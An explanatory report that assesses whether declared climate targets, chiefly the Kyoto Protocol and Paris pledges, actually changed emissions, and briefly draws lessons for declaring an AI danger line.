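# Whether declared climate targets changed emissions, and what that implies for a declared danger line on AI

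## What a climate target is and how its effect is measured

A climate target is a declared limit on greenhouse gas emissions, or on the warming they cause, usually with a date attached. Governments began to adopt such limits in the 1990s, around the time they signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty under which states still negotiate on climate. Companies and banks later declared targets too. A few of these targets carry legal penalties, but many are statements of intent.

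Emissions records show whether emissions rose or fell, but not why. A country can meet its target because its factories closed, or miss it despite doing a great deal to cut emissions. Judging a target's effect therefore requires estimating what the country would have emitted if it had not declared one, which nobody can observe.

### Kinds of target

The broadest kind of climate target is a temperature goal, a declared limit on global warming. The best-known is in Article 2 of the *Paris Agreement* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2016), adopted in December 2015. It commits the parties to holding warming "well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels" and to pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. The parties share this goal, and the treaty doesn't assign any state a portion of it, so if warming exceeds the limit, nobody can identify which state broke the commitment.

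A national emissions limit applies to a particular state. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, developed countries accepted legally binding limits, with a penalty for exceeding them. The Paris Agreement relies instead on nationally determined contributions (NDCs), the climate pledges that each country sets for itself. Every party must prepare a pledge that it "intends to achieve", pursue domestic measures towards it, and submit a new one every five years that goes further than the last. The agreement does not require any country to meet its pledge. The rule that ambition may only rise depends on peer pressure and is not enforced, according to *The Paris Agreement at Ten Years*, a study by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries.

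Some pledges limit carbon intensity, meaning emissions per unit of economic output, rather than total emissions. A government can keep such a pledge while emitting more. If intensity falls by 20% and the economy grows by 50%, emissions rise by 20%.

Net zero means that removals from the atmosphere balance the remaining emissions. Article 4 of the Paris Agreement sets this balance as a global aim for the second half of this century, and governments and companies have since chosen their own dates. A net-zero date often falls long after the people who announced it have left office, so its effect in the meantime depends on the nearer-term steps that come with it. A finance goal is a commitment about money, such as rich countries' promise of $100 billion a year for climate action in poorer ones. Article 2 includes a looser goal of making "finance flows consistent with" low emissions, without giving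 a sum. Even when donors meet a finance goal in full, it lowers emissions only to the extent that the money pays for things that would not otherwise have happened.

In the 1970s the Yale economist William Nordhaus remarked in passing that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside its range over the past several hundred thousand years (Carbon Brief, *Two degrees*, 2014). The Stockholm Environment Institute suggested 2°C as a limit in 1990, while warning that ecosystems might respond unpredictably above 1°C. The 1992 climate convention set the aim of preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate but gave no number. European environment ministers endorsed 2°C in 1996, and the UN talks wrote it into the Cancun Agreements of 2010, which also recognised that a limit of 1.5°C might prove necessary, according to the World Resources Institute. Small island states had been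 demanding the lower limit since at least 2008 (Climate Home News, *A brief history of the 1.5C target*). In May 2015 a UN review based on interviews with some 70 experts concluded that 1.5°C was technically feasible (Scientific American, *Has the Original U.N. Climate Goal Been Forgotten?*). Halfway through the Paris summit that December, about 114 governments backed it, by Climate Analytics' count (2015). The full scientific assessment came after the summit. *A history of the 1.5°C target* (Cointe and Guillemot, 2023) traces the goal to a political push within the negotiations and describes its later endorsement by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, in a special report.

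### Met, effective, strict enough

Asking whether a target "worked" may mean asking whether the country met it, whether the target changed what the country did, or whether it was strict enough for the danger in question. These questions can have opposite answers, as two invented countries show.

Country A promises to cut its emissions by 5% over ten years. Its coal plants are old and gas is cheap, so it would have cut 8% without promising anything, and 8% is what it cuts. Country B promises 30%. Its economy is growing, and without a target its emissions would have risen by 2%. It cuts 15%. The effect of a target is the actual change minus the change that would have happened anyway:

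- Country A: −8 − (−8) = 0
- Country B: −15 − (+2) = −17

Country A can announce that it beat its target even though the target had no effect on its emissions. Country B delivered only half of what it promised, but its emissions are 17 points lower (in percent of the starting level) than they would have been without its target. Grading countries by compliance would rank A above B, although only B's target reduced emissions.

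A target's strictness is a separate matter. Suppose a fair contribution to the temperature goal would be a 40% cut from each country. Then Country B's promise was 10 percentage points too weak, even if kept, and Country A's was 35 points too weak. Analysts call the total shortfall across the world's pledges the emissions gap.

Even careful writers mix up these questions. *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, by Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues, calls the 2°C goal "ineffective in triggering the required emission reductions". That description would fit a goal that had no effect at all, but also one that had a large effect and still fell short of what was required. The article also points out that no scientific assessment ever defended 2°C as a safe level, and describes the number as a compromise between what policymakers thought achievable and what they thought tolerable.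 Whether a pledge is "strict enough" therefore depends partly on how much risk people are prepared to accept, and for whom.

In this report, a target "binds" if it changes what an actor does when keeping it means giving something up, whether or not it has legal force. Country A's target would not bind even if it were law and carried fines, because Country A gave up nothing to keep it.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

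The counterfactual is what would have happened without the target. The invented example gave it, but in real cases someone has to estimate it. The crudest estimate assumes that emissions would have stayed at their level in the year of the promise, and so credits the target with every change since. In the example, that would credit Country A's target with 8 points it did not cause, and Country B's with 15 when the true figure is 17. A slightly better estimate extends the earlier trend forward, which works as long as nothing else disturbs the trend.

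Difference-in-differences compares countries that adopted a target with countries that did not. The analyst works out how much emissions changed in each group, then subtracts the non-adopters' change from the adopters' change. If emissions over five years go from 100 to 88 among the adopters and from 100 to 103 among the others, the changes are −12 and +3, and the estimated effect is −15. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that moved both groups' emissions equally, such as a worldwide rise in the oil price.

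This estimate assumes that without the target, the adopters would have followed the same path as the rest (economists call this parallel trends). There is good reason to doubt that assumption, because targets are voluntary and a government that expects its emissions to fall anyway has the least to lose by promising a cut. This problem is known as selection. Suppose the adopters' emissions were already falling by one point a year and would have kept falling at that rate, reaching 95 without a target. The true effect would then be −7, less than half of the estimated 15-point reduction.

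Selection also affects what treaties contain, because states choose which treaties to write and seldom put much work into one they expect to break. Some scholars had observed that states mostly comply with treaties despite little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement matters little. In response, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who hears few wrong notes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestra that rehearses less may have chosen easier music. They therefore propose judging a treaty by its "depth of cooperation", the difference between what it requires and what states would have done without it. By that measure, Country A's promise has a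 depth below zero.

The usual remedy for unequal trends is the synthetic control, which builds a comparison for one country out of several others. It goes roughly like this:

1. Collect many years of emissions data for the country from before it adopted the target.
2. Assemble a pool of countries that had no such target and that it plausibly did not affect.
3. Find the weights (half of one country, say, with 30% of a second and 20% of a third) at which the blend tracks the real country's past emissions and the things that drove them.
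4. Keep the weights fixed, let the blend run on past the start date, and read the gap between it and the real country as the effect.
5. Repeat the exercise on countries from the pool, which had no target. If gaps of the same size turn up there too, the result may well be chance.

Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, applied the synthetic control method to three European and North American air pollution agreements, using global emissions data from 1970 to 2008. Most earlier studies had found that the first agreement, the 1985 Helsinki protocol on sulphur dioxide, had no effect. Isaksen found that emissions were 23% below the synthetic control after five years and 22% below after ten. Under the other two protocols, emissions after ten years were 18% below the synthetic control for nitrogen oxides and 20% below for volatile organic compounds.

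Isaksen reran the design of one of the earlier studies and traced most of the disagreement over sulphur to how that study dealt with unequal trends. It fitted a separate trend line to each country. When a treaty lowers emissions gradually, such a line absorbs the decline that the analyst is trying to measure.

The new result has its own weakness, because it depends on the start date. Isaksen counts from 1980, the base year for the promised cuts, reasoning that governments anticipated the cuts and began early. Counting from 1987, when the protocol entered into force, leaves a small effect that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Isaksen concedes that countries whose emissions were already falling in the early 1980s may have been more willing to ratify, and matching on the years before 1980 cannot rule that out. The reply is that the parent convention dates from 1979, so the effect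 of the whole undertaking should be counted from then. That seems fair, but it makes the study better evidence for the effect of a decade of negotiation and joint effort than for the effect of the number written into the protocol. A good result for sulphur also does not carry over to carbon dioxide. *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies* (Almer and Winkler, 2017) used synthetic controls to study the Kyoto Protocol and found very little evidence of an effect among the major emitters with binding targets.

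Shocks complicate every method. If a recession in the earlier example took 20 points off Country B's emissions with or without the target, Country B would cut emissions by 35% and exceed its promised 30%, but the effect of the target would still be 17 points. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of a recession that hits both groups equally. If the recession hits adopters harder, the extra fall in their emissions looks like an effect of the target, and a boom among adopters hides a real effect. The collapse of the Soviet bloc was so large a shock that Isaksen excluded the former Soviet and Yugoslav states and Germany instead of trying to correct for it.

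A target may also affect emissions in the comparison countries. Neighbours without a target may copy the cleaner technology, which makes the target's effect look smaller than it was. A steelworks may also move to a country without a limit, which is known as carbon leakage. Emissions then rise in the comparison group, so the target's effect looks larger than it was and global emissions fall by less than estimated.

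When nearly every country has joined an agreement, as with the Paris Agreement, few are left for comparison. The OECD study used a survey because many of the effects it was looking for, such as a shift in political priorities, are hard to quantify or do not show up in short-term data. It gathered 248 responses from government officials and other climate experts, who had to imagine a world in which the agreement never happened. Their answers are useful as informed opinion about that counterfactual, but they do not measure emissions.

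### How a target could change behaviour

An estimated effect is more credible if researchers can explain how the target caused it. The simplest way is through policy. A target can help a ministry win cabinet approval for a carbon tax or an efficiency standard that might otherwise have been rejected, and researchers can check whether the law came after the target and was written to meet it. Targets can also change investors' expectations before the law changes. A company considering a coal plant that would run for forty years has to guess what the rules will be in the 2050s, and it may not build the plant if it takes the target seriously. This is one reason it is hard to choose the date from which to measure a target's effect.

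Courts offer a third route, since a judge can hold a government to a goal it has declared. The climate scientist Andy Reisinger told RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, that the International Court of Justice had made 1.5°C a central part of countries' obligations. He also said that warming would peak at about 1.7°C in the very best scenarios. A goal can evidently keep some legal use after the world can no longer stay under it.

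Reputation affects governments and firms that mind being seen to fail, but only if somebody publishes the figures. Reciprocity, where each state cuts emissions because the others do and would stop if they stopped, ought to matter most between rivals. Downs and his co-authors modelled reciprocity for two states that would each charge tariffs of 100% if left to themselves. To sustain a treaty that lowers tariffs by 5%, each side must be ready to suspend cooperation for two periods after a violation. No threat, even of never cooperating again, could sustain a cut deeper than about 37%. As a treaty gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from keeping it. The scholars they were answering would say that most violations come from vague wording or weak administrations, and that help and openness do more good than punishment. Those scholars could be right about shallow treaties,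 and Downs and his co-authors about treaties that demand large changes.

The same difficulties apply to proposals for a danger line on AI, a level declared in advance that developers and states must not cross without stated safeguards. One such line would concern the erosion of human control, the gradual loss of people's ability to steer institutions as decisions pass to AI systems. A developer that publishes a limit may have planned to take the precautions anyway, and too few companies build the most advanced systems to form a comparison group. Climate policy has some three decades of declared limits among nearly two hundred competing states, and many of those limits became expensive to keep.

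## The Kyoto Protocol's binding national limits

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted on 11 December 1997, was the first agreement to set legally binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of particular countries. Most later climate pledges are not legally binding. If legal force is what makes a target change behaviour, the change should be visible in Kyoto's record.

### Who had a limit, and how a country could meet it

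The protocol set limits for 38 developed countries and "economies in transition", meaning the former Soviet bloc. China, India and the other developing countries could ratify it without taking on a limit. Together, the countries with limits agreed to keep their average annual emissions from 2008 to 2012 5.2% below the 1990 level. *The Effect of Kyoto Emission Targets on Domestic CO2 Emissions* (Almer and Winkler, 2012) lists national targets ranging from 72% of the 1990 level, for Luxembourg, to 127%, which allowed a country to emit over a quarter more than it had in 1990.

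Each country received a fixed number of allowances and, at the end of the five years, had to hold one for every tonne it had emitted. A country that had emitted too much could buy spare allowances from another country with a limit, or earn credits by paying for a project that cut emissions in such a country. It could also buy credits from projects in developing countries through the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). Under the protocol, such purchases should only supplement cuts at home. *Environmental and economic effectiveness of the Kyoto Protocol* (Kim, Tanaka and Matsuoka, 2020) points out that, in practice, a government can easily use them as a substitute.

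Trading allowances does not in itself weaken emissions limits. If one country overshoots by 10 million tonnes and buys allowances from another that cut 10 million tonnes more than it had to, the total is the same as if both had met their limits exactly. But if the seller never needed the allowances, no cut offsets the buyer's extra emissions. CDM credits carry a similar risk. Each credit lets its buyer emit an extra tonne in exchange for a tonne saved by a project elsewhere, so world emissions stay the same only if the project would not have gone ahead without the money from selling credits.

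### The penalty and the exits

A country that ended the period short of allowances had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%. A government that was 100 million tonnes over its limit would lose 130 million tonnes from its next allowance. It would also lose the right to sell allowances, which would matter little to a country that needs to buy them.

All of this depended on a country getting a next allowance, and in 1997 nobody had agreed any limits for the years after 2012. A country that stood to lose 130 million tonnes could ask for a target 130 million tonnes looser, refuse to take a new target, or leave the protocol on a year's notice.

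The penalty did not apply to countries that had not ratified the protocol, and the United States, the largest emitter among the industrialised countries, never ratified it. *The Economist* predicted in December 1997 that the US Senate would not approve the protocol, and in March 2001 the US government announced that it would not ratify, presumably because China and India had no limits. Its refusal left the other countries' limits in doubt for years, because the protocol could enter into force only once 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. Without the United States, reaching 55% required Russia, which ratified in November 2004. The protocol took effect in February 2005, less than three years before the limits began to apply.

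Canada ratified the protocol, but its emissions moved further and further from its target. It gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011. The withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the commitment period ended, so Canada never had to buy allowances to cover its shortfall or accept a deduction for it.

### Full compliance, mostly without effort

Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment*, examined the final figures, which became available at the end of 2015. Of the 36 countries that took part in full, 27 stayed within their emissions limits. The other nine (Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland) exceeded theirs but made up the difference through the trading mechanisms, so all 36 complied.

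As a group they stayed far below their combined limit, by an average of 2.4 GtCO2e a year (billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, expressed as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect). Most of this was "hot air", the surplus that the former Soviet bloc held because its limits were so loose. The limits used a 1990 baseline, from before the collapse of Soviet industry. By the time governments negotiated them, emissions in Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours had already fallen far below the promised levels, and nobody expected them to climb back soon. Like the invented Country A, these countries promised less than they were going to do anyway.

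Shishlov and colleagues put hot air at 2.2 GtCO2e a year, which leaves 0.2 of the group's surplus. Generous rules for counting the carbon that forests and land absorb contributed another 0.4. If the United States and Canada had taken part, the surplus would have been about 1.0 smaller. They conclude that none of these factors on its own would have pushed the group over its limit, even without the 0.3 GtCO2e a year of CDM credits. That is correct, but the factors operated together. If the figures can be added, then without hot air and the land rules the group would have exceeded its combined limit by about 0.2 GtCO2e a year, or by about 1.2 if the United States and Canada had also taken part.

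The recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis also helped countries comply. It came in the first year of the count, and because the limits applied to tonnes and not to carbon intensity, a cut in emissions counted equally whether a factory had closed for lack of orders or switched to cleaner fuel. The emissions totals alone don't show how much the recession contributed, since that depends on what these economies would have emitted without the crash. Its contribution did not have to be large to matter, because the margin outside the hot air was 0.2 GtCO2e.

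A compliance rate of 100% therefore says very little about whether the limits did anything, as Downs and his co-authors would have predicted.

### Four estimates of the effect

Several economists have tried to estimate what the committed countries would have emitted without Kyoto. Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, were among the earliest, and a journal version followed in 2012. Almer and Winkler published largely negative findings in 2017, and their working version, *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies* (2015), gives results for each country. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used generalized synthetic control, an extension of the synthetic control method that can handle many treated countries at once. The latest study, *International environment agreements and emissions reduction* (Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari,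 2026), uses a staggered difference-in-differences, which allows for countries joining in different years. It also covers the Doha Amendment, the 2012 agreement that set a second round of limits for 2013 to 2020.

| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aichele and Felbermayr | 40 countries, 1995–2007 | Difference-in-differences with instrumental variables | Emissions at home about 7% lower; emissions from consumption no lower |
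| Almer and Winkler | 15 Western countries with limits, 1980–2010 | Synthetic control, country by country | No significant and lasting reduction in any of them |
| Maamoun | 153 countries, 1995–2012 | Generalized synthetic control | About 7% lower |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 197 countries, 1990–2020 | Staggered difference-in-differences | About 9% lower for Kyoto; no clear effect for Doha |

The four studies measure different things, so the three results of 7 to 9% don't outweigh the fourth just because they are the majority.

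The 2026 estimate is the easiest to dismiss, because Nguyen and colleagues count a country as treated from the year it ratified the protocol, whether or not it had a limit. Fiji (which ratified in 1998), China (2002) and Afghanistan (2013) are all in the treated group, although Kyoto required no cuts from them. The article states that every country ratified (the United States did not), so it compares countries that had ratified with countries that had not yet done so. That comparison measures at most the effect of ratification, and cannot support the authors' interpretation that a country which "has pledged to reduce emissions" emits about 9% less than one which has not.

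The timing is also odd. The estimated effect reaches its full size three years after ratification, which for the many countries that ratified in 2002 means 2005, when the protocol had only just entered into force. Ratification allowed developing countries to host CDM projects, which might have lowered their emissions a little, but Almer and Winkler noted in 2012 that the CDM barely existed before 2005.

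The Doha result has the same defect, since developing countries could also ratify the amendment without a limit. Nguyen and colleagues also report that the parallel-trends assumption fails when they examine Doha separately, which is one reason they combined it with Kyoto. They detected no clear effect, and the amendment may have had a small effect or none.

### Why the other three disagree

Aichele and Felbermayr compared countries with limits to countries without them. Between 1997–2000 and 2004–07, carbon dioxide emissions per person grew by an average of 4% in the committed countries and 20% in the others. Much of that 16-point gap could reflect differences between the kinds of countries that did and did not take on limits, rather than the limits themselves. To deal with this, they looked for something that predicts whether a country took on a Kyoto limit but does not itself affect emissions,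 and mainly used membership of the International Criminal Court. A state that joins one ambitious UN-sponsored treaty is more likely to join another, and a war crimes court has no direct effect on emissions. They found that Kyoto commitments left emissions about 7% lower than they would otherwise have been, using only the part of commitment predicted by court membership and earlier population growth, and allowing for economic growth.

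The instrument is clever but imperfect. Governments that joined the court may favor international rules in general, and such governments may have been tightening their energy policies in these years for other reasons. Aichele and Felbermayr control for EU membership and for the number of other environmental treaties a country had ratified, which partly addresses this problem. Their data end in 2007, the year before the limits began to count, so any effect they found came from preparation. Such an effect is plausible, because power stations take years to plan and the protocol called for "demonstrable progress" by 2005, but it is not evidence of what governments did once the limits applied.

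Almer and Winkler make a more basic objection: difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, and the trends here were not parallel. From 1980 onwards, emissions were roughly flat in the committed countries but climbed elsewhere, and climbed faster after 2000. When Almer and Winkler balanced the earlier trends, they no longer found significant reductions.

They built two synthetic twins for each country, one from richer countries without limits and one from individual US states, which are industrialised and never had a limit. Canada's emissions stayed within 3% of the first twin's and ranged from 5% below to 13% above the second's. Across 15 countries and nine years, the main results contain only one statistically significant reduction, for Belgium in 2005. Finland, Spain and Norway emitted significantly more than their US-based twins in at least four years.

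Individual estimates of this kind are noisy, however. Even before the countries ratified, the typical gap between a country and its twin ranged from 2% (Japan, against US states) to 19% (Sweden, against other countries), and a true effect of 7% would be hard to detect with gaps as large as Sweden's. Some of the later estimates are not believable as effects of a treaty, such as the one that puts Norway 77% above its blend of US states in 2010. The 2012 version of the study, which covered seven countries up to 2004 and counted from the protocol's adoption in 1997, found a significant reduction for Britain, but the later version did not.

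A finding of "no significant effect" therefore doesn't show that there was no effect. But noise alone should scatter the estimates around the true value. If every country had cut emissions by 7%, the average across the 15 should be below the average of their twins, and it is level or slightly above. This is not decisive, because countries measured against the same pool share that pool's errors, but it makes a uniform 7% cut among the large Western emitters hard to believe.

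Maamoun argues that the protocol should be judged by its effect on the group. In Climate Foresight's interview *Yes, it was a success*, she says the protocol is collective by nature, because a country that cuts emissions achieves little unless the others cut theirs. Pooling does have a statistical advantage, since an average over many countries can reveal an effect too small to detect in any one of them. The argument about incentives is less persuasive. If the protocol led governments to act because others were taking part, the effect would still have to appear in some countries' emissions. An average reduction of 7% is compatible with no change in Canada and a large change elsewhere, and it does not show which countries cut their emissions.

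The estimated effect also depends on the starting date. Kim and colleagues matched committed countries to similar ones without limits and compared them up to 2008 from two starting points. With a 1997 start they found no significant effect, and with a 2005 start they found that committed countries' emissions were roughly 12% lower. They conclude that the protocol took time to work. But the same model estimates that commitment lowered a country's economic output by about 7% in those three years, which seems too large an effect for a treaty whose limits most members met easily. More likely, developing economies were growing faster than rich ones anyway, and the matching did not fully remove the difference.

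The protocol probably lowered domestic emissions in the countries with limits by between 0% and 7%. The lower half of that range seems more plausible for the large Western emitters, because the higher estimates rely on comparison countries whose emissions were already following a different trend.

### Emissions that moved abroad

Even a real 7% cut at home may not have reduced global emissions. Kyoto limited emissions within a country's territory but not those from producing its imports, so emissions could shift to countries without limits, which is known as carbon leakage.

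Aichele and Felbermayr measured each country's carbon footprint, meaning its emissions at home plus those that went into its imports, minus those that went into its exports. They traced goods back through their supply chains, so a machine assembled in one country from parts made in two others counted emissions from all three. In their preferred estimates, a Kyoto commitment lowered emissions at home by 7% but did not lower the footprint. It raised net carbon imports, as a share of emissions at home, by about 17 percentage points (14 in the published version). They conclude that leakage cancelled out the savings. In later work on trade between pairs of countries, they found that the limits led committed countries to import around 8% more embodied carbon from uncommitted ones.

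China's entry into the World Trade Organization could also explain this result. Most countries ratified Kyoto in 2002, just as China was joining, and Chinese exports would have surged with or without a climate treaty. When Aichele and Felbermayr reran the analysis without China, the domestic reduction shrank to about 5%, but the rise in the import share was still 16 percentage points, so China alone does not explain the result.

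Eastern Europe is a bigger problem for the leakage account. Some of the strongest apparent leakage comes from countries that joined the EU in 2004 and 2007, but their Kyoto limits were so loose that they had no reason to push production abroad. The environmental rules they had to adopt for EU membership are a more likely cause. More generally, a limit drives industry abroad only if it makes staying more expensive, so if Almer and Winkler are right that the limits changed emissions little at home, the limits would have caused little leakage.

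### What legal force added

The best evidence that Kyoto's limits bound anyone comes from the nine countries that exceeded their limits and covered the gap with allowances and credits. The protocol had set a number in tonnes, a common method of counting and a deadline, so these countries could not simply announce that they had fallen a little short. They spent money on allowances and credits that they would have had no reason to buy without a limit. How far the purchases lowered world emissions depends on what each government bought. Spare allowances from the former Soviet bloc would not have lowered emissions at all, while credits from a wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built would have lowered them by the full amount.

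But together the nine exceeded their limits by only around 1% of the emissions that Kyoto capped. Canada, which faced a much larger bill relative to its size, withdrew. Legal force seems to have been enough to make governments pay a modest sum to stay in good standing, but it gave the other parties no way to collect a large one.

The Protocol also had no means of keeping members for a second round. The Doha Amendment set a target of 18% below 1990 levels for 2013 to 2020, but neither Japan nor Russia ratified it. Any country that had missed its first limit would have had the shortfall, plus 30%, deducted from its second-round allowance. The amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

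## The Paris pledges and the emissions gap

The Kyoto Protocol set negotiated limits backed by a penalty. Under the Paris Agreement, each government writes its own pledge and faces no penalty for missing it. Nearly every country joined on those terms, including China and India, but the terms also let each government decide how much, if anything, to give up.

### How the pledge cycle works

Each party submits a nationally determined contribution to the UN and chooses its form. The target may be a number of tonnes, a cut from a past year's emissions, a cut from what the party expects to emit otherwise, or a lower carbon intensity. Many developing countries divide their pledge into an unconditional part, which they say they will meet with their own resources, and a conditional part, which depends on money or technology from abroad.

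Governments submit new pledges every five years. Most of the earlier pledges set a target for 2030, and those due in 2025 set one for 2035. Between rounds, governments report their emissions and progress, normally every two years, and outside experts review the reports. Every five years the parties also assess their combined progress towards the temperature goal, in what is called a global stocktake. The first ended in Dubai in 2023, and the next is due in 2028. Governments are supposed to use the findings when they write their next pledge, which should go further than the last.

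The Paris Agreement sets no penalty for a government that misses its pledge and, unlike the Kyoto Protocol, does not deduct the shortfall from the country's next target. Its compliance committee can ask why a government has not submitted a pledge, but may not punish it. A government that wants to leave the agreement has to give a year's notice.

If Downs and his co-authors are right that deep cuts need enforcement, a treaty like the Paris Agreement can sustain only shallow promises. Its defenders can answer that governments expected the first promises to be shallow and counted on later rounds to deepen them. Governments have now been through three rounds, so this claim can be tested.

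### Two gaps

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes an annual *Emissions Gap Report* that compares the pledges with the temperature goal. For a future year such as 2035, its researchers estimate three levels of global emissions:

1. what countries would emit under the policies they have already adopted;
2. what they would emit if they all kept their pledges;
3. what they could emit in a scenario that limits warming to a given temperature, with a stated probability.

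The implementation gap is how far emissions under current policies would exceed the level countries have pledged. The emissions gap is how far that pledged level exceeds the level consistent with the Paris temperature goal.

Neither gap measures the effect of the pledges. "Current policies" already include any law that a government passed because of its pledge, so projected emissions under those policies don't show what emissions would have been without the pledges. A government can also have a small implementation gap either because it passed stronger laws or because it promised very little.

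UNEP released its latest edition on 21 October 2026. It estimates that the world emitted 58.4 GtCO2e in 2025, give or take 5.5. That is about 0.1 less than in 2024, a difference too small to tell whether emissions fell. Fossil fuel emissions rose, but land-use emissions fell enough to offset the increase, partly because wildfires burned less than in 2024.

If governments stick to their current policies, warming could reach 2.8°C by 2100, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). If they keep all their pledges and continue with similar efforts, it could reach 2.6°C, or 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. Warming could exceed these estimates. UNEP gives a 66% chance that it would stay within 2.6°C if countries kept their pledges.

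Most of the drop in projected warming from 2.8°C to 2.1°C would come from the promises with the latest deadlines. Keeping the pledges would lower the projection by 0.2°C, and meeting the net-zero targets would lower it by another 0.5°C. The net-zero dates range from 2040 to 2070, and most countries have chosen 2050, according to National Herald's *Current climate pledges to cut emissions by just 6 pc by 2035* (2026).

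The cuts that countries have promised are also far smaller than the cuts in UNEP's scenarios. The blog Desdemona Despair (2026) reproduces the figures from UNEP's executive summary, all relative to 2025:

| | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries keep all their new pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Scenario that stays below 2°C | 11% (range 0–23%) | 24% (range 9–51%) |
| Scenario with the lowest overshoot of 1.5°C | 18% (range 15–36%) | 45% (range 30–60%) |

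The UN climate secretariat separately estimates that the pledges would cut emissions by 6% by 2035, or 9% with the conditional parts. Its figures are lower than UNEP's largely because it measures from 2019, when emissions were lower. UNEP says emissions have grown by about 0.8% a year over the past decade, which would put the 2019 level at roughly 56 GtCO2e. Measured from that level, UNEP's 11–15% cut becomes about 7–11%, close to the secretariat's estimate.

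### The 2035 gap in tonnes

UNEP puts the 2035 emissions gap at 16 GtCO2e, the difference between what countries would emit if they kept every pledge, including the conditional parts, and emissions in the lowest-overshoot scenario. The gap to the below-2°C scenario is 6 GtCO2e.

The percentages in the table imply a slightly larger gap than UNEP's 16 GtCO2e. A 15% cut from 58.4 leaves 49.6 GtCO2e and a 45% cut leaves 32.1, a difference of 17.5. The pledged level does not seem to be the problem, because Johan Rockström, the director of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, also put it at around 50 in National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*. Subtracting UNEP's 16 from 50 leaves about 34 GtCO2e, a cut of 42%, which is too far from 45% for rounding to explain. A different total for 2025 is not a good explanation either, because a lower total would narrow this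 mismatch but widen the one for the 2°C scenario, where the percentages give 5.3 and UNEP gives 6.

The discrepancy probably arises because each benchmark summarises many model runs, and the typical percentage cut across those runs may not match the typical level in tonnes. A discrepancy of 1.5 GtCO2e is minor when the required cuts range from 30% to 60%. The figure of 16 is better because it compares two levels directly.

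Comparing the gap with earlier years is a bigger difficulty, because a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that governments have promised much more. The 2025 edition put the 2035 gap at 23 GtCO2e for 1.5°C and 12 for 2°C, according to Global Issues' *Deliver Emission Cuts, or Risk Locking the World Into ‘Catastrophic Warming’* (2025). A year later the figures were 16 and 6. Yet UNEP found that the pledges submitted since the previous edition had made a negligible difference to its warming projections, according to Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* (2026).

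The gap shrank because UNEP changed the scenarios it measures against. The old 1.5°C scenario allowed warming to exceed the limit by less than 0.1°C and assumed that countries would start deep cuts in 2020. They did not, and UNEP now considers that scenario no longer achievable. The new 1.5°C and 2°C scenarios both start the cuts in 2025. The new 1.5°C scenario lets warming peak at 1.7–1.8°C around the middle of the century, with about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist who worked on the report, described the result on social media as "a smaller gap but a worse future" (Rogelj (2026)). Measured against the old 1.5°C scenario, the gap would have been 25 GtCO2e, slightly more than the year before (assuming that both editions count the conditional pledges in the same way).

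The new scenario permits more warming but is no easier to follow. It would require countries to cut emissions by 5.7% a year from 2025 to 2035, whereas the old benchmark required an average of 5.0% a year from 2019 to 2030. Countries would also have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air over the century and store it permanently. That is around eight years of global carbon dioxide emissions, and UNEP doubts it can be done at that scale.

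UNEP had good reason to make the change, because a scenario in which governments act in 2020 does not help a government decide what to do in 2026. It also published the old figure alongside the new one. But the benchmark now depends partly on past failure. If governments delay for another five years, emissions at current levels will add about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and 0.1°C of peak warming, and researchers will need another scenario with a later starting point. Anyone who declares a danger line faces the same choice once the line is almost certain to be crossed. They can keep measuring against it, which soon stops being useful, or measure against the best outcome still available, which makes the shortfall look smaller than it is.

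### Late, unchanged and lax pledges

Governments were due to submit their 2035 targets in 2025. By September of that year, only 60 countries, with 63% of global emissions, had submitted or announced one, according to Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025). By the end of August 2026, the secretariat had 127 new pledges covering 154 parties (the EU submits one for all its members). About 40 parties still had not submitted one. Among the G20, the major economies that produce about three-quarters of global emissions, Argentina, Saudi Arabia and the United States had not submitted a new plan with a 2035 target.

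What a pledge contains matters more than whether it arrives on time. The treaty's defenders expected pledges to go deeper each round, but there is little evidence that they have. Governments may strengthen their 2030 targets at any time, but in 2025 no G20 member had done so in the new round, and by October 2026 only Mexico had. Climate Action Tracker, a research project that assesses 40 countries, found in November 2025 that almost none had updated its 2030 target, according to Common Dreams' *'Little to No Measurable Progress' on Climate* (2025). The 2035 targets don't make up for this. The International Energy Agency (IEA) finds in *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* that the new pledges imply a yearly pace of cuts not significantly higher than that of the 2030 pledges that countries revised around 2021.

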